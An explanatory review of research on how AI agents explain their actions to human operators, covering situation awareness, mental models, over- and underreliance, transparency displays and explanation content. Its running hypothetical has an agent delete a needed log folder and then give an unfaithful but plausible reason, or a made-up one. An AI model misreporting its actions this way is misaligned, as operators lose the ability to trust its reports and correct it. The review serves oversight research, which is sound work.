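# Explaining AI actions to human operators: content, form and limits

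## What does an operator need to understand about an AI's action?

When an AI system recommends something or acts on a person's behalf, it often also explains why. Researchers in computer science, psychology and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have examined what these explanations should contain, whether they help people make better decisions, and whether they are true.

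Suppose a company's server is running out of disk space, and the person responsible for it tells an AI agent, a program that uses software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, to free some. A few minutes later the agent reports that 60 gigabytes are free and that a folder of old logs is gone. The person may want to know exactly what the agent did, including whether it deleted the folder or moved it, what goal it was serving, and why it picked this folder and not the cache of downloaded installers next to it. They may also want to know how sure the agent was that nobody needed the logs, and what it will do next, since the disk is still nearly full.

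An operator can tell almost nothing about an agent's action from the instruction alone. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) reports that people tend to give agents high-level prompts that leave much of the task open. The agent fills the gaps, and its choices can do damage. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, names agents deleting the wrong files as one of two safety problems that need solving.

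The person in the example is an operator, someone who supervises an AI system and can accept, correct or stop what it does. Accepting means letting the deletion stand and the agent carry on. Correcting could mean restoring the folder from a backup and telling the agent to compress old logs in future. If no backup exists, the operator can only correct future deletions. Stopping means halting the agent before it does anything else. The operator mostly needs to know why the agent chose the folder and how sure it was to decide whether to accept the deletion, and what the agent is about to do to decide whether to stop it.

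Supervising an AI agent is a different job from using ordinary software. A person who issues a command and watches the computer execute it has little to supervise, but nobody can watch an agent this way when it runs for hours. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes the new role as monitoring, intervening when necessary and dividing limited attention among several agents. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) says the role requires a usable mental model of the system, sufficient situation awareness, the authority to intervene, and time to act before harm occurs. An explanation can supply some of the understanding but not the authority, and reading it uses up some of the time to act.

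### Situation awareness

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening around them and what will happen shortly. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies report on people working with AI in military operations, uses the definition from a 1988 paper by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. Endsley divided awareness into three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status into the near future.

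In the disk-space case, perception is noticing that the log folder is gone and that 60 gigabytes are free. Comprehension is realising that these logs were the only record of last year's payments, and that the agent treated their age as a sign that nobody wanted them. Projection is seeing that an agent that deletes by age will next delete the second-oldest folder, which holds the backups. An operator can reach one level and miss the next, as when someone reads the report and is pleased with the free space without realising that the payment records are lost.

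The committee cites a review by Endsley that found 47 studies, in a variety of domains, in which situation awareness predicted performance. This makes awareness a reasonable design goal, although the link does not prove that raising awareness raises performance. *Testing and Evaluation* summarises earlier experiments which found that a higher degree of automation improves routine performance and often lowers workload, but also reduces people's awareness and makes them recover less well when the automation fails.

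Endsley (2019), in *Explainable and Transparent AI*, turned the three levels into a list of what an operator has to understand. The list includes the questions from the example (what the system is doing, why, and what it will or can do next) and two that the operator there did not think of. The first is what information the system has and lacks about the situation. In the example, the agent may have had no way to find out that auditors were due in March. The second is the limits of the system's performance, which the operator needs to know to judge whether it will cope with coming conditions or need help. Explanation in the strict sense answers the "why". Display transparency, a real-time view of the system's actions, plans and predictions, covers much of the rest.

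Projection is the hardest level to reach with an agent. *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies the three levels to agents and points out that an agent's path is not fixed when the person starts it, because intermediate results redirect the plan. An operator who understood the plan at the start may therefore be wrong about it twenty minutes later.

### Mental models and how they go stale

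Operators predict an agent's next step using a mental model, a working picture of how the system behaves and where it fails. A mental model is more general than situation awareness, which concerns this server at this moment, and it changes more slowly. After half a year of working with the agent, the operator in the example might have concluded that it only deletes files that a program can regenerate, and would then need only to glance at the report.

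People build such models mostly from experience. In *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), participants had to decide when a machine translation was bad enough to request another, and gradually got better at spotting the errors that mattered. A good model of a system's failures can be very useful. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), people played a combat game with AI systems that the researchers had sabotaged to fail in particular situations, for instance when an enemy stood in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants who understood the flaw made better decisions about when to switch the AI on. They could also move their own units to lure the enemy out of that quadrant and avoid triggering the flaw.

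But the system can change while the operator's mental model of it stays the same. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect with a game in which paid online workers sorted objects into defective and not defective. An AI recommended a label and was right 80 percent of the time. A worker who accepted the label earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. A worker who declined it got the correct answer from a perfect but costly procedure and earned nothing. Workers who always accepted would therefore earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), so they could make money only by learning where the AI failed, for example on blue squares.

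Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers replaced the AI with one that was right 85 percent of the time. For some workers, the new version failed only on a subset of the cases the old one had got wrong, such as small blue squares, and their earnings rose. For others, it made mistakes on objects that the old version had labelled correctly. Those workers did worse than people who had received no update, because they had to relearn when to trust the AI. The game was designed to isolate this effect, so workers could not learn to judge the objects directly. By contrast, the operator of a server knows something about servers and may catch a new kind of error unaided. But the workers also saw the result of every decision immediately, while an operator may not discover that the logs mattered until the auditors ask for them.

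Bansal and colleagues also proposed a measure of how far an update respects what people have learned:

compatibility = (cases that both versions get right) ÷ (cases that the old version got right)

A score of 1 means the update brings no new errors. When the researchers retrained simple classifiers on more data for three tasks (predicting reoffending, credit risk and death in hospital), the scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76, although every new classifier was more accurate than the one it replaced. The old classifiers had learned from only 200 examples and the new ones from 5,000, a bigger jump than in most updates. Updates to large language models can also introduce new errors. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models on judging whether a document answers a search query. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to version 3.5 produced regressions, cases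 that only the older model got right, at a rate of 4.8 percent with one prompt and 11.5 percent with another.

An operator may not know that anything has changed. The National Academies committee warns that developers can update a system remotely with little notice, and a system that learns can change without an update. Lou and colleagues add causes specific to agents: a new system prompt or safety policy, access to more tools, or a memory that alters which information the agent retrieves. Suppose the operator once told the agent that it could delete some old logs. If the agent stored that remark as a general preference, its behaviour has changed, and the operator's quick glance relies on half a year of experience that is now out of date. Endsley concluded that operators of such systems "can't just train once and be done". An explanation can help by exposing the change. A note that the agent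 deleted the folder because of a stored preference would alert an operator who had never meant to express one.

### Reliance and its two errors

Reliance is whether a person goes along with an AI's output or action. It differs from trust, which is an attitude. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure the two, notes that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it.

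Overreliance means accepting an AI's output or action when it is wrong, as when the operator lets the agent destroy the only payment records. Underreliance means rejecting or needlessly correcting something that was right, as when the operator spends an afternoon restoring logs that nobody will open. Safety discussions focus on overreliance, but underreliance is also a problem, because an operator who undoes everything the agent does gets no benefit from it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces the distinction to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who called the two errors misuse and disuse of automation. The paper also counts it as overreliance when a person hands over a decision that should have stayed with a human. By that definition, letting the agent decide which financial records the company keeps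 was already overreliance before the agent deleted anything.

The two errors need separate measurement, because a change that reduces one can increase the other. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) measured both among teams that answered questions with the help of two AI systems. The teams did not use correct help in 3.9 percent of the cases where it was available, and the AI led them to abandon a correct answer in 1.7 percent of the cases where they had started with one. But overreliance rose above 10 percent when both AI systems agreed on a wrong answer.

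How often people accept an AI's actions is a poor guide to either error. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of its requests for permission to run a command. If nearly all the commands are safe, 97 percent could be about right. To test whether people were telling safe commands from dangerous ones, the company had a research vendor swap one request for a clearly dangerous command in sessions with 1,053 paid testers. Only 13.6 percent caught it, and the share fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real operator, and Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing most of these requests with an automated check. Even so, the figures strongly suggest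 widespread overreliance.

Users reject 39 percent of the plans that the same agent presents for approval. A plan sets out what the agent intends to do, while a permission request concerns a single command, and people probably push back more when they have more to judge. They may also reject plans because they would prefer another approach, so the gap is only suggestive. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often when something looked unusual. Approving fewer individual steps therefore does not mean supervising less, but operators who work this way rely heavily on their mental model to recognise what is unusual.

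### Faithful, plausible, useful

An operator can find an explanation clear and convincing even if it is not faithful or useful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes these three qualities. Faithfulness is how far an explanation reflects what produced the behaviour. Plausibility is how understandable and convincing it seems to a person. Utility is whether it helps that person achieve a goal, which for an operator means deciding correctly whether to accept, correct or stop the AI's action.

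Suppose the agent in the example chose the log folder only because it was the largest one it had permission to delete. The folder's age played no part. Now imagine three explanations of this choice.

An agent that deletes a folder of logs because it is the largest folder might tell the operator that the logs were past the company's 90-day retention period. A busy operator would probably accept this plausible explanation. But it is unfaithful, and it leads the operator to expect that the agent will leave recent files alone. The agent could next delete this morning's database export, because that is the next-largest folder.

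Or the agent might print the score it computed for each of 4,000 folders, in the order it computed them. That output is perfectly faithful, but few people could make sense of it, and it would not help the operator decide anything in the time available.

Finally, the agent might write that it deleted the logs because the billing team no longer exists. The operator knows this is false, and the explanation has nothing to do with how the agent chose the folder. It still happens to be useful, because it prompts the operator to call the billing team, learn that they need the logs, and restore them.

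A single explanation can have all three qualities, as in "I deleted the largest folder I had permission to delete, and I did not check whether anyone uses it." The invented cases show only that none of the qualities guarantees another, so an experiment that measures one has not measured the rest. Researchers can ask people how convincing an explanation is, and they can count correct decisions. Faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody can directly observe a language model's decision process, so researchers have to test for it indirectly.

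### From rule traces to agents

Explanations of AI systems have had to cover more over the decades. MYCIN, an early expert system that advised doctors on infections, reasoned with explicit rules, so it could explain a conclusion by listing the rules that had led to it. The National Academies committee credits these explanations with improving trust and insight, but notes that they tend to include more than a person wants to know and can rest on reasoning the person does not follow. Systems that learned from data had no such rules to list, so researchers developed methods that explain one prediction at a time. These include LIME, which fits a simple model to the system's behaviour around a single case, and SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the features of the input. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) argues that explaining an agent means explaining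 a trajectory, a whole sequence of states, actions and observations, rather than a single prediction. Scores for the words in the operator's instruction would not reveal that, six steps before deleting the logs, the agent had misread a directory listing. In the agents' runs that the paper examined on two benchmarks, losing track of the current state was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones, and LIME and SHAP could not reliably locate what had gone wrong in a particular run. The evidence for that kind of error is in the trace, the record of the agent's steps and stated reasons. But traces are often too long and complex for an operator to inspect, as *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) points out, and most of the tools that analyse them are for developers looking for bugs.

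## How does explanation differ from other forms of transparency?

An operator can learn about an agent's work from its trace, an explanation or a live display. These are all forms of transparency, which covers any means of understanding and predicting an AI system. Some engineers use the word in the opposite sense. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, note that a remote-controlled robot can count as transparent when its operator stops noticing the machine and feels present at the remote site. Someone who supervises an AI needs transparency in the first sense.

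### Display transparency and explainability

The 2022 National Academies report divides transparency into display transparency, which gives a real-time view, and explainability, which gives the logic, process or factors behind an action or recommendation afterward. In the disk-space example, a live display might show that the agent has queued a command to delete the log folder while the operator could still stop it. An explanation read an hour later of why the agent chose that folder would come too late to save the logs, but it would give the operator a better idea of what to expect next time.

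The committee therefore thinks displays and explanations help at different times. In fast-moving work, it expects people to decide mostly from the display, while explanations improve the mental model they bring to later situations. When people have time to read and think, both can affect the current decision. This is the committee's judgement, not an experimental result.

Endsley had made a similar distinction in 2019, in which explanations are separate from the system's outputs, while transparency is part of the interface that the operator already uses. Endsley's example was the Boeing 737 Max 8, with its MCAS flight-control software and its "AOA Disagree" alert. The alert should appear when the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors give different readings. It does not explain anything the software does, but a pilot who sees it learns at once that one of the sensors may be wrong.

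Explanations can come before the action. If the agent proposes to delete the folder and waits for approval, the operator can read its reasons before deciding. Designers can also anticipate a question by having an AI give its reasons with its decision, or even before it. The National Academies committee still considers such explanations backward-looking, because the AI has already made its choice. People usually ask for an explanation to understand something, but the committee notes that they sometimes ask to check the other party's reasoning, as a teacher does with a student. An operator who asks the agent why it deleted the logs may well be checking its reasoning.

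These exceptions are a problem for a distinction based on timing. *A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI as Incomprehensible, Interpretable, or Understandable* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2021) bases the distinction on content instead. It defines transparency as disclosing information and explainability as clarifying it. In its example, a rescue robot that proposes searching the kitchen has disclosed its intention. If the robot adds that its sensors show two trapped people there, it has explained the intention. It can do both before anyone moves. The same distinction applies to predictions. "I will delete the backups next" is a disclosure, and "because they are the next-largest folder" is an explanation.

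The definition by content is better for deciding whether a message answers "why". But an operator also needs to know whether the answer will arrive in time to act on it, and the committee's definition covers that.

### Six forms compared

Operators encounter more specific forms of transparency than these two, and the table compares six of them using the disk-space example. The last column matters most when something has gone wrong, because an agent that misunderstood what it was doing may repeat the misunderstanding in its account of its actions.

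| Form | In the example | Question it answers | When it is available | AI's own account or independent record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status display | Disk 91 percent full; deleting old logs; backups next | What is the AI doing, and what comes next? | While the agent works | Both: the operating system measures the disk, but the agent supplies its plan |
| Explanation | "I deleted the largest folder I had permission to delete" | Why did it do this? | Usually after the action, sometimes before | The AI's own account |
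| Action log | The delete command, with its time, target and result | What exactly did it do, and in what order? | During the work and afterwards | Independent record, if software outside the agent writes it |
| Confidence figure | "80 percent sure that nobody needs these logs" | How likely is it to be right? | Together with the advice or action | Usually the AI's own estimate, which people can compare with past results |
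| Documentation of known limits | "The agent cannot detect whether people still use a folder" | Where does it tend to fail? | Before the task | Independent of the AI's account, but not of the developer |
| Inspection of the model's internals | Measurements of activity inside the model as it chose the folder | What computation led to the choice? | Mostly afterwards, to specialists with access to the model | Independent record, which specialists have to interpret |

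An action log and an explanation are most useful together. The log can show that the agent deleted a folder, but not why. The explanation gives a reason, which the log can sometimes show to be false. If the agent reports that it picked the largest folder, but the log contains no command that measured folder sizes, the operator has grounds to doubt the explanation. A log that the agent writes itself is a much weaker check, since it could contain the same mistakes as the explanation. Even a trustworthy log may be too long to read, so its presentation also matters.

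A single confidence figure can combine several kinds of uncertainty. The National Academies committee uses a model by Endsley and Jones that separates four. The data may be missing or unreliable, as when the agent could not read some of the folders. The system may have misinterpreted good data, for instance by taking old files for unwanted ones. Its prediction of how the situation will develop, such as how fast the disk will fill up again, may be uncertain. The chosen action may not have the desired result. An operator who sees only "80 percent sure" cannot tell which of these is the problem, and the remedy depends on which it is. The operator could fix the first by giving the agent access to the folders, but would have to ask the billing team about the second.

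Documentation describes the system in general, so it cannot reveal that a particular deletion was a mistake, but it can tell the operator in advance which deletions to check. In *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming*, Holder, Huang and colleagues suggest that release notes could describe the variety and age of the data that a system learned from. They also warn that vendors often train users on polished demonstration data that highlights what the system does especially well. They recommend training users with real data from the users' own site and letting them experience failures before they encounter them on the job.

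Verhagen and colleagues use Walmsley's distinction between functional and outward transparency. Functional transparency concerns a system's inner workings, either in general or for one decision, and includes inspection of internals. Outward transparency, which includes documentation, concerns what developers and users should know about the system, such as its design choices, capabilities and limits. An operator with a nearly full disk can use a note about the system's limits immediately, but would need a specialist to interpret the model's internal activity.

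### The three levels of the transparency model

A live display has limited space, so its designers have to choose what to put on it. The most widely used guide in experiments is the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model. Chen, Procci and colleagues developed it at the US Army Research Laboratory and described it in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). They adapted Endsley's three levels of awareness, which describe what a person must grasp about a situation, to describe what an interface must convey about an agent.

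Level 1 is basic information about the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. For the disk-space agent, this could be "Goal: free 60 gigabytes. Proposed action: delete the log folder."

Level 2 is the reasoning behind the action, including the constraints and opportunities the agent took into account. The display might add that the agent ranked folders by size and left out those it had no permission to change.

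Level 3 is the agent's projection: the predicted consequences, the likelihood of success or failure, and the uncertainty of these predictions. Here the display could warn that the disk will be full again in nine days and that the agent has no information on whether anyone uses the logs.

Level 2 of the display shows why the agent is acting as it is, while it is still at work. Explanation is therefore one layer of the display in this model, and it need not be a written sentence. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe displays for a robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers. These used a battery indicator for the robot's status, a time symbol for its current priority, a red box beside a clock for an expected loss of time, and a light red border for uncertainty.

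In Endsley's theory, each level of awareness builds on the one below. Chen and colleagues did not think transparency has to work this way. An operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, without the reasoning in between. All 17 studies in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues compared less transparency with more along a single scale, which is a poor way to test whether operators can do without the reasoning.

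More transparency should not always produce more trust. Chen and colleagues expected a display that shows an agent is unreliable to lower people's trust in it, and they judged an interface by whether people accept the agent's correct decisions and override its wrong ones. They also listed an error that is neither overreliance nor underreliance, in which the operator correctly overrides the agent but then makes a wrong correction. For example, an operator might stop an agent from deleting logs, then free the space by deleting the backups.

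### Effects on decisions

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the three levels on people directing several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a preferred plan and a backup. Each participant completed eight missions with level 1 information, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three. In three of each set of eight, the agent's recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

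People made better decisions as the display became more transparent. The National Academies committee quotes the size of the gains:

| Information added | Correct use of the agent | Correct rejection of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (level 2) | +11 percent | +12 percent |
| Uncertainty (level 3) | +2 percent | +14 percent |

Showing the agent's reasoning thus helped reduce both underreliance and overreliance, while the uncertainty information helped almost entirely with overreliance. Each participant saw only three wrong recommendations at each level, so the study tested only briefly whether people would reject them. The agent's errors were also of a kind that is easy to spot when its reasoning is displayed. A participant who knew the commander's intent could see what was missing from the agent's considerations, much as an operator who knows that auditors are coming could notice that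 the agent considered only folder size.

A later experiment on a similar task did not reproduce the gain in rejections. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose between two unmanned vehicles on 200 missions, with an automated adviser that was right 75 percent of the time. In half of the missions, the students also saw how the adviser had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account. Among students who saw no confidence information, this raised the acceptance of correct advice from 85 to 91 percent, but the rejection of wrong advice rose only from 72 to 73 percent.

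The students could have found the errors on the display. When the adviser overlooked a relevant condition, that condition's symbol was missing from a bar chart, and when it miscalculated an effect, the chart showed the wrong number. But to notice this, they had to compare the chart with a map and a list of alerts within 25 seconds. The adviser also made harmless slips in a tenth of the cases where its advice was right, so an error on the chart did not prove that the advice was wrong. Checking an agent's arithmetic may be harder than noticing that it ignored something you already know, which would explain why this result differs from that of Mercado and colleagues.

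In the same experiment, about half of the students saw whether the adviser was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and the researchers told them these labels meant 90 and 60 percent. The labels were accurate by design but brought no overall improvement. Students accepted more correct advice when confidence was high (91 percent, against 87 when it was lower) but caught fewer errors (64 percent, against 74). The labels affected how readily students agreed but did not help them tell good advice from bad. Tatasciore and colleagues also describe an earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter of pilots deciding how to respond to ice on their aircraft. Confidence information that changed with the situation made the pilots less likely to follow the automation blindly, but many of them rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right.

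Reviews of the wider literature are mostly favourable to transparency. The National Academies committee cites a review of 15 studies by Wickens and colleagues, which found significant support for the idea that transparency counteracts the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people perform worse when they have to step in after automation has been doing the work. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) summarises a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which found that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed. The meta-analysis also found that transparency made people depend more on the automation, which helps only when the automation is right.

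Rajabiyazdi reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, which could not establish across ten studies that transparency improves task performance on average. This does not show that transparency has no effect, and the result may partly reflect how much the displays and tasks differ between studies. Van de Merwe and colleagues did not pool their 17 studies because many reported too few statistics. Twelve of the 17 tested students or other people without expertise in the job, and the samples ranged from 10 to 176 participants.

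Whether transparency helps seems to depend on the kind of supervision. In the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, it generally helped people who had to accept or reject an agent's proposals, or who watched an agent and took over when necessary. The evidence was unclear for people who only monitored. The operator of the disk-space agent could be in any of these positions, depending on whether the agent asks for approval, works under supervision or only reports. In *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, Verhagen (2026) found in simulations that the effects of transparency and explanations also depend on how much the person and agent rely on each other for the task. Other experiments in the dissertation suggest that people take on more moral responsibility when an agent explains the potential consequences of a decision.

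### Workload

More information takes longer to read, and Chen and colleagues expected transparency to increase workload. They thought designers could offset some of the increase by having the agent calculate its chances of success so the operator doesn't have to. Results have been mixed but mostly better than they predicted. Mercado and colleagues found no rise in workload or response time. The National Academies committee cites several other experiments in which people reported no extra workload, and one in which uncertainty information did increase it.

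Workload rose in only two of the studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed. In one, people's eyes rested longer on the more transparent display, and in the other, the researchers attributed the increase to the extra text. Several studies found that workload fell, probably because people no longer had to infer what the agent was doing or hold it in memory.

The most realistic tests suggest that where information is placed matters as much as how much is given. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) describes three experiments with licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, the first two put information about automatic activity next to the relevant components or announced it aloud. Operators responded faster to disturbances and found the task less complex.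 In the second experiment, their situation awareness improved when the announcements included what had failed and why. This is evidence that a short explanation can help operators while they work.

In the third experiment, an agent ran the start-up of the whole plant, and separate screens displayed its activities. Operators reported no more workload with these screens than without them, but they became worse at detecting deviations in the plant. They may have been paying attention to the agent and less to the reactor. Because the workload scores did not reflect this decline, an unchanged score is weak evidence that added information is harmless.

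### The dispute about timing

Researchers disagree about whether operators should get this information during the task. Endsley favours real-time displays because operators with outdated mental models need to see what the system is doing now.

Christopher Miller, another human-factors researcher, argued in *Delegation and transparency* (2014) that people usually cannot follow everything automation does, and why, if it is to save them any mental effort. Organisations mostly introduce automation so that people can do more in the same time, and operators are least able to read extra information when they are busiest. In some settings the information cannot reach the operator at all, as when an enemy jams a military radio link. Miller later proposed "displaced transparency", which moves much of the information to training, planning and briefings before the task, or to debriefings and reviews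 after it.

Miller's earlier paper based transparency on delegation, so what an operator needs to be told depends on what they asked for. Under this approach, an operator who told the agent to delete only downloaded installers would not need a report on each deletion, but would need to know as soon as the agent started deleting the logs.

There is some evidence for each side. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* describes an experiment in which people had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice about unmanned vehicles. A more transparent display improved their decisions, as Endsley would expect. But it did not offset the harm from time pressure, which suggests that hurried people could not make full use of it.

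Information given before the task can also help. Pharmer and colleagues had 72 students steer a simulated ship to avoid collisions, using an aid whose turning advice was right in 87.5 percent of cases. Before starting, the students learned that the aid considered safety, efficiency and the rules of navigation. They followed its advice more and steered more safely than participants in an earlier experiment. In a second experiment, displaying the aid's confidence next to each recommendation brought no benefit. The comparison favours Miller only tentatively, because the aid in the earlier experiment had ignored the rules of navigation. The students may have followed the new aid more because its advice agreed with rules they had been taught, not because someone had explained it to them.

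The National Academies committee did not settle the dispute and called for research on what information to show operators at different moments. It also asked whether operators should see the information continuously, in sequence or on demand. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues tested a version of the on-demand option and found that people who chose their own level of transparency used automation no more accurately than people with a fixed level.

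Whether an action can be undone largely determines when the operator of an AI agent needs to know about it. If the agent has moved the logs to an archive, a review after the task is enough, because the operator can move them back. If the agent is about to delete the only copy, the operator needs to know before the command runs. Unlike an aircraft in flight, the agent can usually wait for an answer.

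## Which content conveys the purpose of an action?

An explanation can arrive in time and still not convey why the agent acted. "I deleted the log folder because I had permission to" may be true, but it doesn't explain why the agent chose that folder over the many others it had permission to delete. Researchers studying what an explanation should contain have mostly started with how people explain deliberate acts to each other.

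### Goals, beliefs and valuings

Much of this work builds on the psychologist Bertram Malle. Tim Miller (not the Christopher Miller who proposed displaced transparency) describes Malle's framework in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation. In this framework, people first distinguish intentional from unintentional behaviour. They explain a trip by its cause, such as ice on the pavement, but explain deliberate actions mostly by the person's reasons.

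*Why Bad Coffee?* (Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, 2022) lists Malle's three kinds of reason. A desire is a goal the person wants to achieve. A belief is something the person takes to be true. A valuing is a positive or negative attitude to an action or its outcome, such as liking snow. When someone has several options, a valuing is usually a preference for one over the others.

In the disk-space example, the agent's goal was to free 60 gigabytes, and it believed that the log folder was the largest one it could delete. It may also have preferred one large deletion to many small ones. Each of these reasons calls for a different correction. An operator who disagrees with the goal has to change the instruction. If the belief is false, the agent needs better information. If the preference is the problem, the operator can tell the agent to delete small disposable files first, but is unlikely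 to think of this without knowing about the preference.

People also explain deliberate acts without giving reasons. They may cite what shaped the person's reasons, such as personality or culture, or what allowed the act to succeed, such as skill. Someone could similarly explain the agent's action by saying that its developers trained it to finish tasks quickly, or that it had administrator rights. Both facts would interest someone investigating the loss of the logs, but neither conveys what the agent was trying to do.

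The wording of an explanation can also signal that a reason is only a belief. Miller describes Malle's comparison of two answers to why a woman went back into her house. One says that her key is still inside, and the other says that she thinks it is. Both give the same reason, but the second hints that the speaker may not share her belief. Similarly, an agent that reports "I assumed that nobody uses this folder" shows the operator a belief they can check, whereas "nobody uses this folder" reads like a fact.

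Knowing an action's purpose helps people predict what will happen when something gets in the way. Miller repeats an example in which Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, would climb it or knock it down, while iron filings drawn to a magnet would stop at the wall. An agent with a goal behaves more like Romeo. If the operator locks the log folder, an agent that still needs 60 gigabytes will look for another folder to delete.

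Purposes are less useful for explaining failures. In experiments that Miller reviews, people generally explained ordinary successful actions by their goals, but gave more weight to unmet preconditions when an action failed. If Fred comes back without a coffee, "he did not have enough money" explains why, but "he wanted a coffee" does not. Likewise, an operator whose agent has failed to free any space needs to know what blocked it.

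### Purposes in machines

People readily describe machines, and even simple shapes, as if they had minds. In 1944, the psychologists Heider and Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around, and the viewers described the shapes' intentions, emotions and personalities. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations (2025)* sorted the explanations people expect from robots and found references to what a robot knows, wants and perceives.

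*People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studied whether such explanations also seem better to people. In the study, 54 participants watched short animations of traffic and explained the actions of a blue car. Half of them were told that the car was self-driving, and the other half were told only that it was a car. For each animation, participants described what the car did and explained why it took these actions over others to reach its goal, what had influenced it, and what changes to the scene would have made it act differently. A separate group of 382 people rated 986 of the answers, excluding the plain descriptions.

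The best predictor of an answer's rated quality was how far it seemed to refer to the car's goals, desires or intentions, ahead of references to other drivers, the road layout or traffic laws. Participants included a purpose, such as waiting to let pedestrians cross, in 38 percent of the plain descriptions, even though nobody had asked for one. The researchers found no difference in quality between explanations of self-driving cars and of ordinary ones. However, they varied whether the car was labelled self-driving only for the people who wrote the explanations, so the result is weaker evidence about whether raters would judge a human driver's reasons differently.

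Answers about how the scene could have been different received slightly lower ratings than the others, although earlier studies had found that people like such counterfactual explanations. Gyevnar and colleagues cite an experiment by Celar and Byrne with a program that judged whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving. People found "if the person had drunk 3 units, they would be below the limit" more satisfying than a statement that five units had put the person over it. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people start looking for purposes when a system is complex enough to seem like an agent. The alcohol program is probably too simple for that, since it only compares a number with a limit.

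The people who wrote the explanations had only seen an animation, and no real car had computed the actions they explained. The ratings therefore measure how plausible the explanations seemed. An AI that invented a purpose for its action could presumably receive equally high ratings.

### Contrastive, selective and social

According to Miller's review, everyday explanations are contrastive, selective and social. Miller also concludes that citing causes explains an event better than citing probabilities.

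Explanations are contrastive because people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else. Philosophers call the event that occurred the fact and the alternative the foil, which often goes unstated. An operator who asks "Why did you delete the log folder?" may have expected the agent to delete the installer cache, compress the logs, or ask first. "Because it was the largest folder" is a good answer if the operator expected the agent to delete the cache, but it is no use if they expected the agent to ask first.

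According to the philosopher Peter Lipton, a contrastive explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q not happening. Reasons that apply equally to both don't explain the contrast. *Contrastive Explanation (2018)* gives the example of someone asking why a bird is not a magpie. Mentioning its beak, feathers, wings and feet doesn't help, because magpies have those too. A good explanation mentions a difference, such as the magpie's white colouring.

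The contrast can also be between two objects or two times. An operator may ask why the agent deletes logs on this server but archives them on another, or why it deletes them today when it archived them last month. An operator whose mental model of the agent is out of date is likely to ask about the change over time.

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills (2024)* notes that people often conflate contrastive and counterfactual explanations. A contrastive explanation compares two options in the situation as it was. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the situation that would have led to a different result: "If the log folder had been smaller than the backups, I would have deleted the backups." The distinction is less clear when a system can give only two answers, such as yes and no.

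Explanations are selective because any event has far too many causes to list. Miller cites a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident, which contains more than 20 events and 30 causes. People tend to pick out causes that are unusual or deliberate. The space shuttle Challenger could not have exploded without oxygen in the atmosphere, but "faulty seals" is a better explanation because oxygen is present at every launch, while faulty seals are unusual.

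Explanations are social because a good one depends on what the listener already knows. In one experiment, participants read a police report about a schoolboy named George who had assaulted someone, then explained the assault to another person. They talked about the circumstances of the fight if they thought this person already knew about George, and about George if they thought the person already knew the circumstances. Miller connects this to the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation, which include giving as much information as the listener needs and no more.

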